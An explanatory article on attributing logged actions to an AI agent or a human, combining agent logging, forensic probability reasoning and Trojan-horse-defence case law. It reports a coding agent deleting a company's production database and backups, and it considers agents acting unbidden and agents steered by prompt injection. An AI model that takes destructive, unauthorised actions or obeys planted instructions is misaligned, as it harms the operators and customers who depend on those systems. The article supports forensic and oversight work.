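# Did the AI agent or a human do it? Testing rival explanations for actions recorded in logs

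## What an agent's log records, and the explanations it leaves open

In digital forensics, attribution means establishing who or what caused an event that a computer recorded. Police examiners, auditors and security teams have long used it to find out whether a particular person was at the keyboard. Now the cause may also be an AI agent, which is a language model that a program runs in a loop and that can act through tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. An agent often works under the account of the person who started it, so an entry under that person's name may record the person's action or the agent's.

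The running example is an invented case. At 02:14 one morning, a command deletes the orders table from a company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The cloud provider's log records the command, the time and the access token sent with it, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. The token belongs to an engineer, who says she was asleep. Her coding agent also uses the token, because some weeks earlier she let the agent work from her command line.

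TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes a real event of this kind at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, erased the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the hosting provider. TechSpot reports the agent's role as settled, but in the invented case nobody yet knows whether the agent was involved.

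### How an agent acts, and which system records each step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows, and other agents follow much the same pattern. The loop begins when the program around the model, called the harness, adds the user's instruction to the end of a longer text, the prompt, which already contains standing instructions, tool descriptions, permission rules and facts about the machine, such as the current folder. The harness then sends the whole prompt to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers.

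The model then returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a specific command in a specific folder. The harness, not the model, makes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no further request. One instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

If the agent deleted the orders table, it might have happened like this. In the evening, the engineer asks the agent to fix a failing database update, then goes to bed. Dozens of tool calls later, the model returns a request to run a deletion command. The harness runs it, the cloud provider accepts the token and deletes the table, and the harness passes the provider's reply back to the model. Each step can leave traces in more than one place.

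| Step | Record from the agent's own software | Record from other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: the engineer types a task, or a schedule starts one | The message, in the transcript | Logs of the chat service or scheduler, if the task came that way |
| Model output: the model returns text or requests a tool call | The request, its arguments and an identifier; sometimes a summary of the reasoning | The model provider's server records |
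| Tool call: the harness runs the command | Any approval, the start time and the duration | The laptop's own record of the programs it ran |
| Result: the database carries out the command and replies | The reply, under the same identifier | The cloud provider's log and the database's log |
| Next step: the harness sends the reply to the model | The next model output | The model provider's server records |

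The transcript, the record of one agent run, is the most detailed of these. In Codex, a tool call and its result carry the same identifier, so a reader can match them. But the transcript has gaps. Bolin shows that the model's reasoning comes back as a readable summary and an encrypted block that only the provider's servers can open. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces earlier material with something shorter, so the text the model worked from at 02:14 may differ from the full history. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) conclude in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* that investigators see only as much of the reasoning as the model's provider chose to release.

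### Records from the agent and records from the systems it touches

According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, can log each prompt, model request, request error and tool result. An optional tracing feature links each prompt to the model requests and tool calls that followed from it, and times the wait for permission separately from the tool's execution. Niemi's guide to collecting these events, written for the software company Elastic, lists another that distinguishes tool calls the software approved automatically from those a user approved. This distinction could be important for the 02:14 deletion, because an approval by hand one second earlier would mean somebody was at the engineer's machine or controlling it.

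Much of this is recorded only if someone enabled it in advance. Tracing is off by default, and even when it is on, it omits the text of prompts and the details of tool calls unless someone enables those too. A company that turned on only tracing would see in the trace that a command-line tool ran at 02:14, but not which command it ran, though the transcript on the laptop may still contain the command. The events also include the user's email address, which identifies the account but not who or what performed the action.

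The systems an agent uses keep their own records, in the same form for all users. CloudTrail, the audit log of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), is typical. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, an entry gives the requested action, the region, the network address the request came from and the client software that sent it. If the engineer and her agent use the same command-line program on the same laptop, all four can be identical. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, finds that logs often show an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as they would show the user's own action. South proposes a credential that names the person and the agent separately.

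AWS logs a marker for calls that agents make to its services through its server for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. A training exercise, AWS's *CloudTrail*, teaches users to find these calls by that marker. For some of these connections, AWS also records the sign-in session, so an investigator can trace a call back to its authorisation. But an agent that runs a deletion command straight from the engineer's command line bypasses that server, so the missing marker would not show whether a person typed the command.

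The two kinds of record also differ in who could have altered them. The transcript usually sits on the engineer's laptop, where she, the agent or an intruder could edit it. None of the three can normally alter the provider's log, but it holds far less about the reasons for an action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the protection of records in four levels: none; a log that accepts only additions; a log whose entries are mathematically chained, so that a change to one breaks the links after it; and a log with digital signatures that outsiders can check. Only two of the existing approaches surveyed in the paper would reveal tampering. Delay does not explain why so few do, since checking each action beforehand and writing a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in the paper's tests.

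Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, and none of the relevant entries contains that field, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events are recorded. In their example, an agent sends an email. The log shows the email but omits that a policy check blocked a first version and that a person approved the second, so an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy. The same reasoning applies to the deleted table. If every field would be the same whether the engineer or the agent deleted it, more entries of that kind would not help the investigator determine who did.

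### The rival explanations

At least six accounts fit the bare log entry.

- The engineer acted. She typed the deletion command herself, and the agent had no part in it.
- The agent acted on instruction. The engineer, who is here its operator (the person or organisation that sets up an agent and gives it its instructions), told it to delete the table or gave it a task that plainly included doing so.
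- The agent acted unbidden. Nothing in its instructions called for the deletion. It might have removed the table to get past an error message.
- Planted text steered the agent. It read a web page, a support ticket or a file in which someone with no authority over it had hidden an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
- An outsider used the token, either from another machine or through malicious software on the engineer's laptop. Defendants have offered courts this explanation since the early 2000s, under the name of the Trojan horse defence.
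- Another automated process or a fault is responsible. A forgotten clean-up job may hold the same token, or the log may be wrong about the account, the time or the event itself.

Cloud logs commonly use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and 02:14 UTC is early evening in California. An entry that looks like the work of an unattended machine at night may therefore fall at the end of an ordinary working day.

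The line between actions a user instructed and actions an agent took on its own is rarely clear. Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those an investigator cannot classify. An action that follows the instruction "Clean up the test data" might belong to any of these categories, depending on what the agent found in the database. The label "user" on a message also doesn't prove that a person wrote it. Codex gives that label to its own description of the working folder. In OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, a main agent can start a helper agent, and the helper's transcript records the main agent's instructions as user messages.

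The explanations on the list also need to be more precise before anyone can test them. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, distinguishes an explanation, which an examiner derives from the findings, from a proposition, which one side puts forward to be tested against the findings. Propositions in a pair must exclude each other. "The engineer did it" and "the agent did it" can both be true, because the engineer may have told the agent to do it. A pair that meets the requirement is "the engineer typed the command outside the agent" and "the harness issued the command after a request from the model", and these two events would leave different records on the laptop.

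### Three questions that people confuse

An investigator can ask which process issued the command, what made that process issue it, and who is answerable for the result. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose the laptop's records show that the harness started the deletion command. That identifies the process, but not whether the engineer asked for the deletion, planted text prompted it, or the agent issued the command without being told to. Even if planted text was the cause, the company may hold the engineer answerable for giving an agent write access to live data, or blame whoever approved that access.

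Some of the confusion arises because papers use the word "attribution" for different things. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), it means searching for the earlier interactions that contributed to an agent's action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the word to authority, using "attribution gap" for calls that carry valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. It rates such calls as more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because they pass every formal check. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, would have each log entry name who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority. It also warns against summaries such as "the agent decided X", because they hide whether someone delegated the decision or the agent made it alone.

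Forensic scientists faced a similar problem with physical traces and divided it into levels. Source-level propositions are about where a trace came from, activity-level propositions are about how it got there, and offence-level propositions are about legal liability, which the Forensic Science Regulator reserves for the court. *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016), the European forensic laboratory network's primer for lawyers, uses a burglary to show how much the strength of evidence can change between levels. At the source level, the DNA profile from blood on a broken window frame was more than a billion times more probable if the blood came from the suspect than if it came from an unknown, unrelated person. At the activity level, the DNA on a hammer's handle was only about 400 times more probable if the suspect had handled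 the hammer than if someone else had and the DNA had reached it indirectly.

An access token identifies the engineer's account almost beyond doubt, but it is much weaker evidence of who or what used the account that night.

When someone asks an agent why it acted, as PocketOS founder Jer Crane did, the model generates a new reply from the question and whatever history it still has. That reply is not a record of what produced the command. In his public post, Crane also dealt with answerability, since he blamed "systemic failures" and not just one mistaken command. Answerability depends on law, contracts and company rules as well as on evidence. The methods that follow concern the other two questions, which process acted and what made it act.

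### Why "consistent with" is not enough

Incident reports often describe the logs as consistent with some account of events. Champod and colleagues call such a statement useless for evaluation until someone has considered the findings under at least one alternative. Gunshot residue on a suspect's hands is consistent with the suspect having fired a gun, but also with having stood near someone who did or having ridden in a contaminated police car. The Forensic Science Regulator lists "consistent" among the phrases to avoid when an expert has only one side's account.

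The likelihood ratio puts the comparison into a number. It is the probability of the evidence if one proposition is true, divided by its probability if the other is true:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | proposition A) ÷ P(evidence | proposition B)

A ratio above 1 supports A over B, a ratio below 1 supports B over A, and a ratio of exactly 1 supports neither. Suppose the cloud provider's log shows that the deletion command came from the network address of the engineer's laptop. That address is equally probable whether she typed the command or her agent issued it on the same laptop, so the ratio is 1 and the address is no evidence for either explanation. The address could be strong evidence against an outsider working from another machine, but it would be almost no evidence against an outsider who had taken control of the laptop.

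Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, shows how far a finding should move an opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of A against B before the finding, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the agent, rather than the engineer, issued the command. The command included an option that skips the usual confirmation prompt. In past records, 60% of the agent's deletion commands included that option, compared with 3% of the engineer's.

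The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.03 = 20. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/4 by 20 gives posterior odds of 5 to 1 that the agent issued the command.

The ratio of 20 means that the finding is 20 times more probable if the agent did it than if the engineer did. Taking it to mean that the agent is 20 times more likely than the engineer to have done it is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. An investigator who started with odds of 1 to 100 that the agent did it would end at 1 to 5 after the same finding. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes the usual division of labour in court, where the expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds and arrives at the posterior odds.

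To compare the six explanations, the investigator multiplies the prior probability of each by the probability of the finding if that explanation is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The investigator can repeat this for further findings, but the Forensic Science Regulator warns that treating related observations as independent counts the same evidence twice. The agent's transcript and its exported events come from the same program, so their agreement adds little to what either shows alone.

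Lund and Iyer (2017), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* that the theory behind Bayes' rule covers a person updating their own beliefs. They say it doesn't justify an expert giving a likelihood ratio to someone else, who might have made different assumptions and reached a different number. They ask experts to show how the ratio changes across a range of reasonable assumptions. Their objection has less force when the same team weighs the evidence and decides what to do, as often happens inside a company, but their request is still sound there. For example, if the engineer's records are thin, her true rate of using that option might be anywhere from 1% to 15%. The likelihood ratio then ranges from 60 down to 4, and the posterior odds from 15 to 1 down to even.

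## Blaming malware, from the Caffrey acquittal of 2003 to R v F in 2025

If the engineer claimed that malicious software on her laptop had deleted the orders table, she would be raising a Trojan horse defence. A Trojan horse, or Trojan, is a program that looks useful or harmless but hides another function, such as downloading files or letting a stranger control the computer. The accused usually accepts that the computer did what the prosecution alleges but denies having made it do so. An engineer whose agent acted on planted text could similarly accept what the agent did but deny having told it to do so.

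### Two cases with Trojans and one without

The defence surfaced in Britain in 2003, in three cases that *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* (Brenner, Carrier and Henninger, 2005) describes. The first was probably the case of Karl Schofield, whom prosecutors had charged with possessing indecent images of children. A forensic expert found a Trojan on his computer and concluded that it was responsible for the images. The prosecutors accepted this and dropped the charges, because they could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Schofield had downloaded anything.

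Julian Green's case, a few months later, is less clear. Police had found 172 indecent images on his hard drive. A defence expert found eleven Trojans, which had probably arrived in unsolicited emails and which connected to "inappropriate sites" whenever Green opened his browser. The prosecution offered no evidence on the 13 charges, and Green went free. But the prosecutor said that the Crown did not accept the expert's conclusions and already had other problems with the computer's history. Apparently the Crown could not rule out that somebody else had planted the images. The outcome therefore shows only that the prosecution could not prove its case against Green, and it leaves open whether the Trojans downloaded the images.

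The third case began on 20 September 2001, when a flood of traffic froze the web server of the port of Houston, Texas. Both sides agreed that the attack came from the computer of Aaron Caffrey, a teenager in Dorset. The prosecution said that he had wanted to knock a chatroom user offline because she had criticised the United States, his girlfriend's country, and that the port's server was only an intermediary. Examiners found attack tools on his machine but no sign of a Trojan. Caffrey, who belonged to a hacker group, said that other hackers had taken control of his computer with a Trojan that edited the logs and then erased itself. The prosecution's expert testified that no such technology existed. The jury acquitted Caffrey after about three hours.

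### What each side has to show, and why a missing trace is hard to use

Brenner and colleagues say that the defence should introduce at least some evidence that malware was on the computer, that somebody else put it there and that the accused did not know about it. In practice a defendant may succeed with less. Caffrey had his own testimony and a systems administrator's evidence that hackers could have done what he described. *It was the big wooden horse your honour*, an article from BCS, the British professional body for computing, points out that the defence need only introduce doubt. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that something possible did not happen.

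Caffrey's claim that a Trojan launched the attack and then erased itself was hard to refute because it was as consistent with a clean examination as the prosecution's case was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful examination finds an ordinary Trojan 19 times out of 20. If an ordinary Trojan launched the attack, the probability of finding nothing is 0.05. If Caffrey launched it himself, from a machine with no other malware, that probability is close to 1, so finding nothing is about 20 times as probable. But if a Trojan launched the attack and erased itself perfectly, the probability of finding nothing is also close to 1. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the clean examination does not count against the defence.

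It doesn't count in favour of the defence either. A program that launches an attack, rewrites the logs and removes every trace of itself is rarer than one that only launches an attack, so the defence's explanation starts with lower prior odds. Other evidence could still help test it. The attack script contained a sentence about Caffrey's girlfriend, Jessica, after whom he had named his computer. That is much more probable if he wrote the script than if a stranger did. The defence seems to have suggested that people he knew from hacking had set him up. This would account for the sentence, but it also narrows the suspects to people who knew about Jessica.

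Jurors sometimes acquit a defendant even when the evidence does not match what his explanation would predict. Prosecutors accused Eugene Pitts, an Alabama accountant, of underreporting his income by more than $630,000, and he blamed a computer virus. His clients' returns were unaffected, though a virus would probably have altered those too, and the jury still acquitted him.

When examiners find no malware, Brenner and colleagues advise them to look for wiping tools and other signs of deletion. When they do find some, they need to determine whether it could have done what the defendant says. Prosecutors can also point to the defendant's skill, since a security professional with a firewall and current antivirus software is less likely to pick up a Trojan by accident. But if police examiners find a Trojan only on a second look, after the defendant has blamed one, the defence can ask how the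 defendant was supposed to have noticed it.

Investigators can also look for traces in places the alleged culprit could not reach. Suppose the engineer says her agent deleted the orders table and then its own transcript. The missing transcript is consistent with her story, but also with the agent never having run that night. The model provider's server records would differ between the two cases, and normally neither she nor the agent could have edited them.

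### Malware that exists only in memory

The prosecution's claim in the Caffrey case that malware could not vanish without a trace now looks weak. *Digital Investigation and the Trojan Defense, Revisited*, by Richard, Case and colleagues, explains that a program can run entirely in a computer's working memory (RAM) and never write anything to the disk. Such malware disappears when the computer restarts. Published research described ways of running programs like this by 2004, and popular attack tools now include them.

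Standard police procedure makes this worse. Officers have traditionally switched devices off at the scene, to prevent further changes, and then copied the disks in a laboratory. Switching a device off destroys the contents of its memory, including any malware there that might have cleared the suspect. An antivirus scan of the copied disk cannot find malware that existed only in memory, and is also poor at recognising new malware that is on the disk.

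Richard and colleagues also want investigators to use memory forensics. The investigator copies a running computer's entire working memory, then searches the copy for active code that has no matching file on the disk, which legitimate software does not normally produce. Analysis tools can extract that code for study, find programs that fake keystrokes, and show whether a web address in memory came from an advertisement, a file or something the user had copied.

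Capturing a computer's memory usually requires an administrator's password, which a suspect may not have to reveal, and malware can interfere with the capture. The analysis takes time and rare expertise, and few smaller police forces do it. Richard and colleagues' claim that memory forensics leaves malware little room to hide holds only for malware still in memory at the time of the capture. For example, a copy made in June will not contain a Trojan that ran in March and disappeared at the next restart.

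Their best example of an innocent user relied on evidence from the disk rather than memory forensics. An employer was about to dismiss someone for visiting pornographic sites at work, and all the other evidence pointed to the employee. Investigators then noticed a suspicious entry in the list of programs that Windows starts automatically. Nearly all antivirus products rated the program harmless, and the few that flagged it misdescribed what it did. Analysts had to take its code apart to learn that it visited pornographic sites without the user's knowledge, a finding that saved the employee's job.

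### How the cases ended

*The first 10 years of the Trojan Horse defence* (Bowles and Hernandez-Castro, 2015) reviewed cases from April 2003 to April 2012 and found that the defence had mixed success. Some defendants showed that malware had been on their computers without their knowledge. Mark Rawlinson, who blamed a virus for about a thousand pornographic photographs, was among those convicted. *Technical Soddi Defenses* (Steel, 2014) found no published acquittal in the United States in the previous ten years in a criminal case where this was the main defence. ("SODDI" stands for "some other dude did it".) Defendants in civil copyright cases had far more success when they said that a stranger had used their Wi-Fi.

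These outcomes don't show how often the defence is true. Prosecutors drop some cases before trial, as they did Schofield's. Ali (2025) writes in *R v F (2025)*, an expert's account of a recent English trial, that few cases get reported and that expert witnesses often never learn how theirs ended.

Matthew Bandy was 16 when Arizona charged him over indecent images of children. In judging whether malware was responsible, the number of infected files on his computer mattered much less than when the malware arrived and what it could do. Richard and colleagues cite his case as a warning because a defence investigator found more than 200 infected files. But Steel reports that a later examination dated the malware to after the offence and found that it could not have downloaded images secretly. Web searches and an online account also pointed to Bandy, who pleaded guilty to lesser charges.

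A jury convicted Julie Amero, a substitute teacher in Connecticut, after pornographic pop-ups appeared on a classroom computer in front of her pupils, although malware was the better explanation. Independent experts later found advertising malware on the machine and found that the pornographic material had loaded at such short intervals that a program had probably fetched it. The court threw out the conviction in 2007, and Amero eventually pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct.

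### Two attempts to measure plausibility

Carney and Rogers (2004), in *The Trojan Made Me Do It*, tried to turn timing of this kind into a test with a known error rate. They imagined a case in which police find five illicit images on a Windows XP computer, and simulated four ways the images could have got there, three times each. They measured seven things, including the gaps between the times the files appeared, the number of thumbnails and the entries in Windows' list of recently opened documents.

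| How the images arrived | Average gap between files in each run |
|---|---|
| Pop-up windows opened and the user closed them at once | 0.25, 0.5 and 0 seconds |
| The user unpacked an innocent-looking archive | 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 seconds |
| An attacker controlled the computer remotely and saved them | 8.75, 10.25 and 21.25 seconds |
| The user saved them on purpose | 5.25, 5 and 4.5 seconds |

The researchers used discriminant analysis, a statistical method for finding the combination of measurements that best separates known groups. With only twelve runs, they could not safely combine more than two measurements, and the analysis selected the average and median gap. Those two sorted all twelve runs correctly. In cross-validation, which tests a rule on cases held back from building it, accuracy fell to 83.3% (ten of twelve runs).

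The gaps clearly separate files that software wrote in a burst from files that a person saved one by one. They are much weaker evidence of whether that person was the owner or an attacker, since both click on images. The attacker's longer gaps may only reflect a slow remote connection or one experimenter's pace. None of the four scenarios included a Trojan that downloaded images by itself, and a programmer could make such a Trojan wait five seconds between files. The design also made some differences inevitable. For example, only the guilty user copied an image to a floppy disk, so a reference to an external device appeared in every guilty run and in no other.

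Carney and Rogers call the study exploratory and warn that the useful measurements may change with the operating system. One record they had planned to use existed in Windows 2000 but not in Windows XP. In the long term, they wanted an expert to be able to testify that there is a 99% chance that someone placed the images intentionally. An error rate alone could not support that statement, because that probability also depends on the prior odds.

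In 2010, Overill, Silomon and Chow, in *A Complexity Based Model for Quantifying Forensic Evidential Probabilities*, took a different approach and counted the work that each explanation requires. Their operational complexity model rests on the idea that the more complicated a process is, the less likely it is to have happened:

complexity of a route = human effort + bytes the computer processes

probability of a route = constant ÷ complexity

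Human effort has its own scale, where pressing or releasing a mouse button counts as 1, pressing a key as 2 and a moment's thought as 12. The constant makes the probabilities of all possible routes add up to 1.

They applied the model to a Hong Kong case about a pirated file shared over BitTorrent, a system for exchanging files directly between users. In the prosecution's version, the defendant copied the file from a disc and shared it. For the defence, they made up a scenario in which a Trojan arrived with the file inside it, shared the file and removed itself. For a 4-gigabyte file, the prosecution's version came to about 4.3 billion units and the Trojan version to about 19.8 billion, which gave odds of 4.6 to 1 for the prosecution, or 82% against 18%.

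Almost all of this result comes from copying. The defendant's 510 units of human effort are negligible next to the billions of bytes processed. The computer processes the file's bytes once in the prosecution's version, but processes the equivalent of 4.6 files in the Trojan version as the program unpacks, copies and deletes, which gives the odds of 4.6. Deletion accounts for 1.8 of the 4.6, although ordinary deletion only marks the space as free without touching every byte. Overill and colleagues recognise part of the problem and suggest counting the copying of a large file as a single step.

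Their other adjustments show how easily the figure changes. When they weighted human effort by a factor of ten million, because people work much more slowly than computers, the odds fell to 2.1 to 1. When they assumed that the computer had an up-to-date malware scanner, the Trojan's probability fell from 18% to 0.36%. That drop depends on a 98% detection rate from antivirus vendors, and the researchers could find no public independent comparison. Richard and colleagues describe detection rates for new malware as notoriously low.

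Both routes leave the same traces by design, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds of 4.6 to 1 are therefore prior odds, based on the assumption that probability falls in proportion to complexity. They don't reflect how common such Trojans are or whether the defendant had any reason to share the file.

Later results varied more widely. *Quantitative evaluation of the results of digital forensic investigations* (Overill and Collie, 2021) reports odds against the Trojan explanation of about 3 to 1 for a single one-megabyte image, or about 198 to 1 with a scanner running. For the five most common computer crimes in Hong Kong, the odds were between 100 and 1,000 to 1. Researchers have since added worst-case error margins to those figures, but these do not test the assumption that simpler processes are more likely. For the deleted orders table, the model would favour the explanation that the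 engineer deleted it if typing one command took less work than running an agent through dozens of tool calls. That would be a poor reason to blame her if the agent made such calls every night.

### R v F, stage by stage

Ali investigated a hacking claim as an expert witness in R v F, and he describes his paper on it as the first case study of how to address the defence in practice. The paper covers only one case, and Ali is reporting on his own work. He also left out dates, software versions and the exact traces, to protect identities and avoid helping people hide evidence, so outsiders cannot check the analysis.

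Police arrested the defendant, F, in early 2022, and a detective found indecent images of children on his iPhone and Android phone. F said someone had hacked the phones.

Ali first assessed whether hacking was feasible from the case papers alone. The defence relied on a phone bill that seemed to show unusual data use while F was in police custody. Ali found that mobile networks bill small amounts of use together, and that the total fitted ordinary background activity. The defence also cited warnings F had received about leaked passwords, but images had turned up in an app that identifies users by their phone number, so a stolen password would not explain them.

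Taking over the phones themselves would have required security flaws unknown to the manufacturers. Such flaws sell for millions of dollars, and the attacker would have needed them for two different operating systems. This makes the prior odds of remote hacking very low, but it doesn't affect the odds that someone picked up an unlocked phone.

Next, Ali searched copies of both phones for traces of compromise, by hand and with the Mobile Verification Toolkit, which Amnesty International developed to detect spying. The search produced matches on the iPhone, all from the small website icons that Safari stores, and Ali concluded that F had been reading about cybersecurity and monitoring tools. An examiner who only counted the matches could have reported them as evidence of hacking. Ali found no sign that the iPhone had contacted an attacker's server, and its built-in restrictions were still in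 place. The Android phone showed no sign of full administrative access or of apps with suspicious permissions.

Nobody had captured the phones' memory at the time, so the search could not rule out malware that had existed only in memory. Ali therefore tried to establish how so many images had reached the phones. Most were in Telegram's cache, where the messaging app keeps copies of media. Telegram automatically downloads the first seconds of a media file, or the whole file if it is small enough. F had asked to join a group and been admitted, and his phone stored images as its members shared them.

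This was stronger evidence against the hacking claim than the clean search. A hacker could have planted images in many places, but if F had joined the group, most of them should be in the Telegram cache. It also explained how there could be so many images without F having pressed a download button an implausible number of times.

The court required a last stage, in which Ali met the detective and they issued a joint statement accepting each other's findings without reservation. The lawyers on both sides then put Ali's conclusions into the list of agreed facts. This spared the jury a contest between experts, which Carney and Rogers had identified as a source of confusion. The agreement was a weaker independent check on the hacking question than it looks, because the detective told the jury that Ali was the expert and that he agreed with him.

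At the trial in late 2025, F accepted that nobody had hacked him. He now said that friends had used his phones while he was intoxicated with drugs. None of the work on malware could test this account, because a friend holding the phone needs no security flaw and leaves no spyware. The prosecutor put it to F that he had asked for indecent images over a Christmas period, when he would have been at home, and that he had changed his story as each defence failed. The change damaged his credibility, but the Christmas timing was better evidence because it was relevant to whether the friends could have done it.

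The Telegram finding raised a separate problem for the prosecution, which under English law had to prove intent as well as the act. Ali concluded that F had probably joined the group and intentionally copied some images, but that the app had downloaded the vast majority without his intending it. An American appeal court faced a similar question in the 2006 Kuchinski case, which Steel describes, and held that prosecutors could not charge a man with possessing images in his browser's cache if he did not know about the cached files and had no control over them. Overill and Chow (2016), in *An approach to quantifying the plausibility of the inadvertent download defence*, recommend checking whether anyone opened, copied or viewed such files, because without evidence of this a defendant can credibly deny knowing they existed.

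The jury in R v F asked how sure they had to be that F had intended to download the material. The judge told them that, to convict on each count, they had to be sure F had meant to download at least one image of the relevant category. Less than an hour later, they convicted him on every count.

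## Weighing rival explanations with probabilities in a Dutch model case

An investigation like the one in R v F produces many findings, ranging from strong to nearly worthless, that someone has to combine. Digital examiners usually do this informally, according to Schramp and Gruber (2026). Examiners at the Netherlands Forensic Institute wanted a more systematic method for cases where a suspect blames a hacker or malware, and their questions led to two papers in 2025. *Formulating propositions in Trojan horse defense cases* (Vink, Schramp and colleagues, 2025) covers how to state the competing explanations. *Evaluating digital forensic findings in Trojan horse defense cases using Bayesian networks* (Vink, Schramp and colleagues, 2025) combines the evidence in a fictional case, using a diagram that links propositions and findings with probabilities. Marouschka Vink's doctoral thesis, *Follow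 the trace* (2025), includes both studies and lists the probabilities used in the diagram.

### Five explanations, and how to state them as propositions

The first paper sorts the ways illegal material can get onto a device into five categories. They cover intentional and unintentional acts by the suspect or by other people, as well as automated processes. For a disputed download, they might look like this:

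- The suspect knowingly downloaded the files.
- The suspect downloaded them unknowingly. According to the expert in R v F, most of the images reached F's phone in this way.
- Someone else knowingly downloaded them, either by remote control or at the keyboard.
- Someone else downloaded them unknowingly, such as a visitor who opened the wrong archive.
- An automated process downloaded them, typically malware.

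The first explanation is the prosecution's case, and the other four are versions of the Trojan horse defence. Each is still only an outline. To turn one into a proposition, Vink starts with what the two sides disagree about. If both accept that the download happened in a particular hour, the examiner reports the hour as an agreed fact and leaves it out of the propositions. If they disagree about who did it, each proposition names an actor. The examiner also includes any other relevant, disputed claim, such as the suspect's claim that he did not know the files were there. When the defence offers no explanation, the examiner can consider several.

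The word "knowingly" is contentious because it describes a state of mind, which makes it part of an offence-level proposition, normally a matter for the court. Vink argues that an examiner with the right expertise may still evaluate findings against such a proposition. This seems right, since the examiner estimates only how probable the traces are if the suspect knew and if he did not, and the court still decides whether he knew. A typed search for a file's name is much more probable if the person wanted the file, while an automatically cached copy may be about equally probable either way. But the examiner then has to judge the behaviour of people as well as software, and much of the result in the fictional case depends on judgments about people.

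### The case of Mr X

Police learn that somebody downloaded illegal files from a file-sharing network on 8 September 2023, and they trace the network address to Mr X. In February 2024 they seize his computer and find 450 of the files, all created between 10:50 and 11:50 on the morning of the download. Mr X says he knew nothing about them and that someone must have framed him by controlling the computer remotely. He also says nobody else had physical access to it at the time.

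An examiner searches a copy of the disk and makes five findings:

- A payment from Mr X's bank account at 11:10 that morning.
- Searches in eMule, a file-sharing program, for terms matching the file names, made before, during and after 8 September.
- The files themselves, stored in the computer's home directory.
- LogMeIn, a program for controlling a computer remotely, but no logs of its use on 8 September.
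- Names matching the files in the list of recently played items in VLC, a media player.

The prosecution's proposition is that Mr X knowingly downloaded the files. The defence's proposition is that someone else with remote access knowingly downloaded them, and that Mr X is unaware of them.

### Building the network

The network begins with the disputed question of who knowingly downloaded the files. Vink first gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for convenience and not as an opinion about Mr X. When the prior odds are 1, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so the examiner can read that ratio from the diagram.

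The second step splits the propositions into activities. If the prosecution is right, Mr X downloaded the files. If the defence is right, a stranger downloaded them and was controlling the computer remotely. A stranger might also have been connected while Mr X downloaded the files himself, and Vink later makes the probability of this depend on how well protected the computer was:

| Probability that a stranger had remote access during that hour | If Mr X downloaded the files | If a stranger did |
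|---|---|---|
| Well-protected computer | 0.02 | 1 |
| Poorly protected computer | 0.10 | 1 |

She also lowers the prior probability of the stranger from 0.5 to 0.3 if the computer was well protected.

In the third step, Vink adds two side questions that the traces can help answer. One is who, if anyone, was using the computer for ordinary purposes around the time of the download, and she suggests checking the 10 to 15 minutes before and after it.

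| Who was using the computer normally? | If Mr X downloaded the files | If a stranger did |
|---|---|---|
| Mr X | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Someone else | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Nobody | 0.05 | 0.80 |

She reasons that Mr X would probably have done other things on his own computer that morning, while a stranger would have wanted to keep the download secret from him. The second side question is who opened or changed the files afterwards. If Mr X downloaded them, she puts the probability that he also opened or changed them at 0.9. If a stranger downloaded them, she puts the probability that the stranger did so at 0.5. She gives Mr X a probability of 0 in that case, because the defence's proposition says he was unaware of the files.

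The fourth step adds the five findings, and the fifth connects them to the activities through two more probabilities. The first is the probability that the activity included the act that leaves the trace. For example, Vink gives a probability of 0.8 that whoever downloaded the files searched for them in eMule. The second is the probability that the act left a trace that was still there when police copied the disk, which she puts at 0.98 for the searches. The search history therefore has a probability of 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 under both propositions. The sixth step adds the computer's level of protection.

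Finally, the examiner sets each proposition to true in turn and reads off the probability of all five findings together. It is about 5% if Mr X downloaded the files and about 0.003% if a stranger did. Dividing the unrounded figures gives a likelihood ratio of 1,428. (A caption in the thesis gives 1,190, but the listed probabilities reproduce 1,428.)

The network connects the findings to each other only through the question of who downloaded the files, so its result is the product of five separate likelihood ratios. The probabilities in Vink's appendix give these values:

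| Finding | Probability if Mr X did it | Probability if a stranger did it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from his account | 0.088 | 0.0049 | 18 |
| Search history | 0.784 | 0.784 | 1 |
| Files in the home directory | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| No remote-access logs | 0.949 | 0.040 | 24 |
| Viewing history | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.84 |

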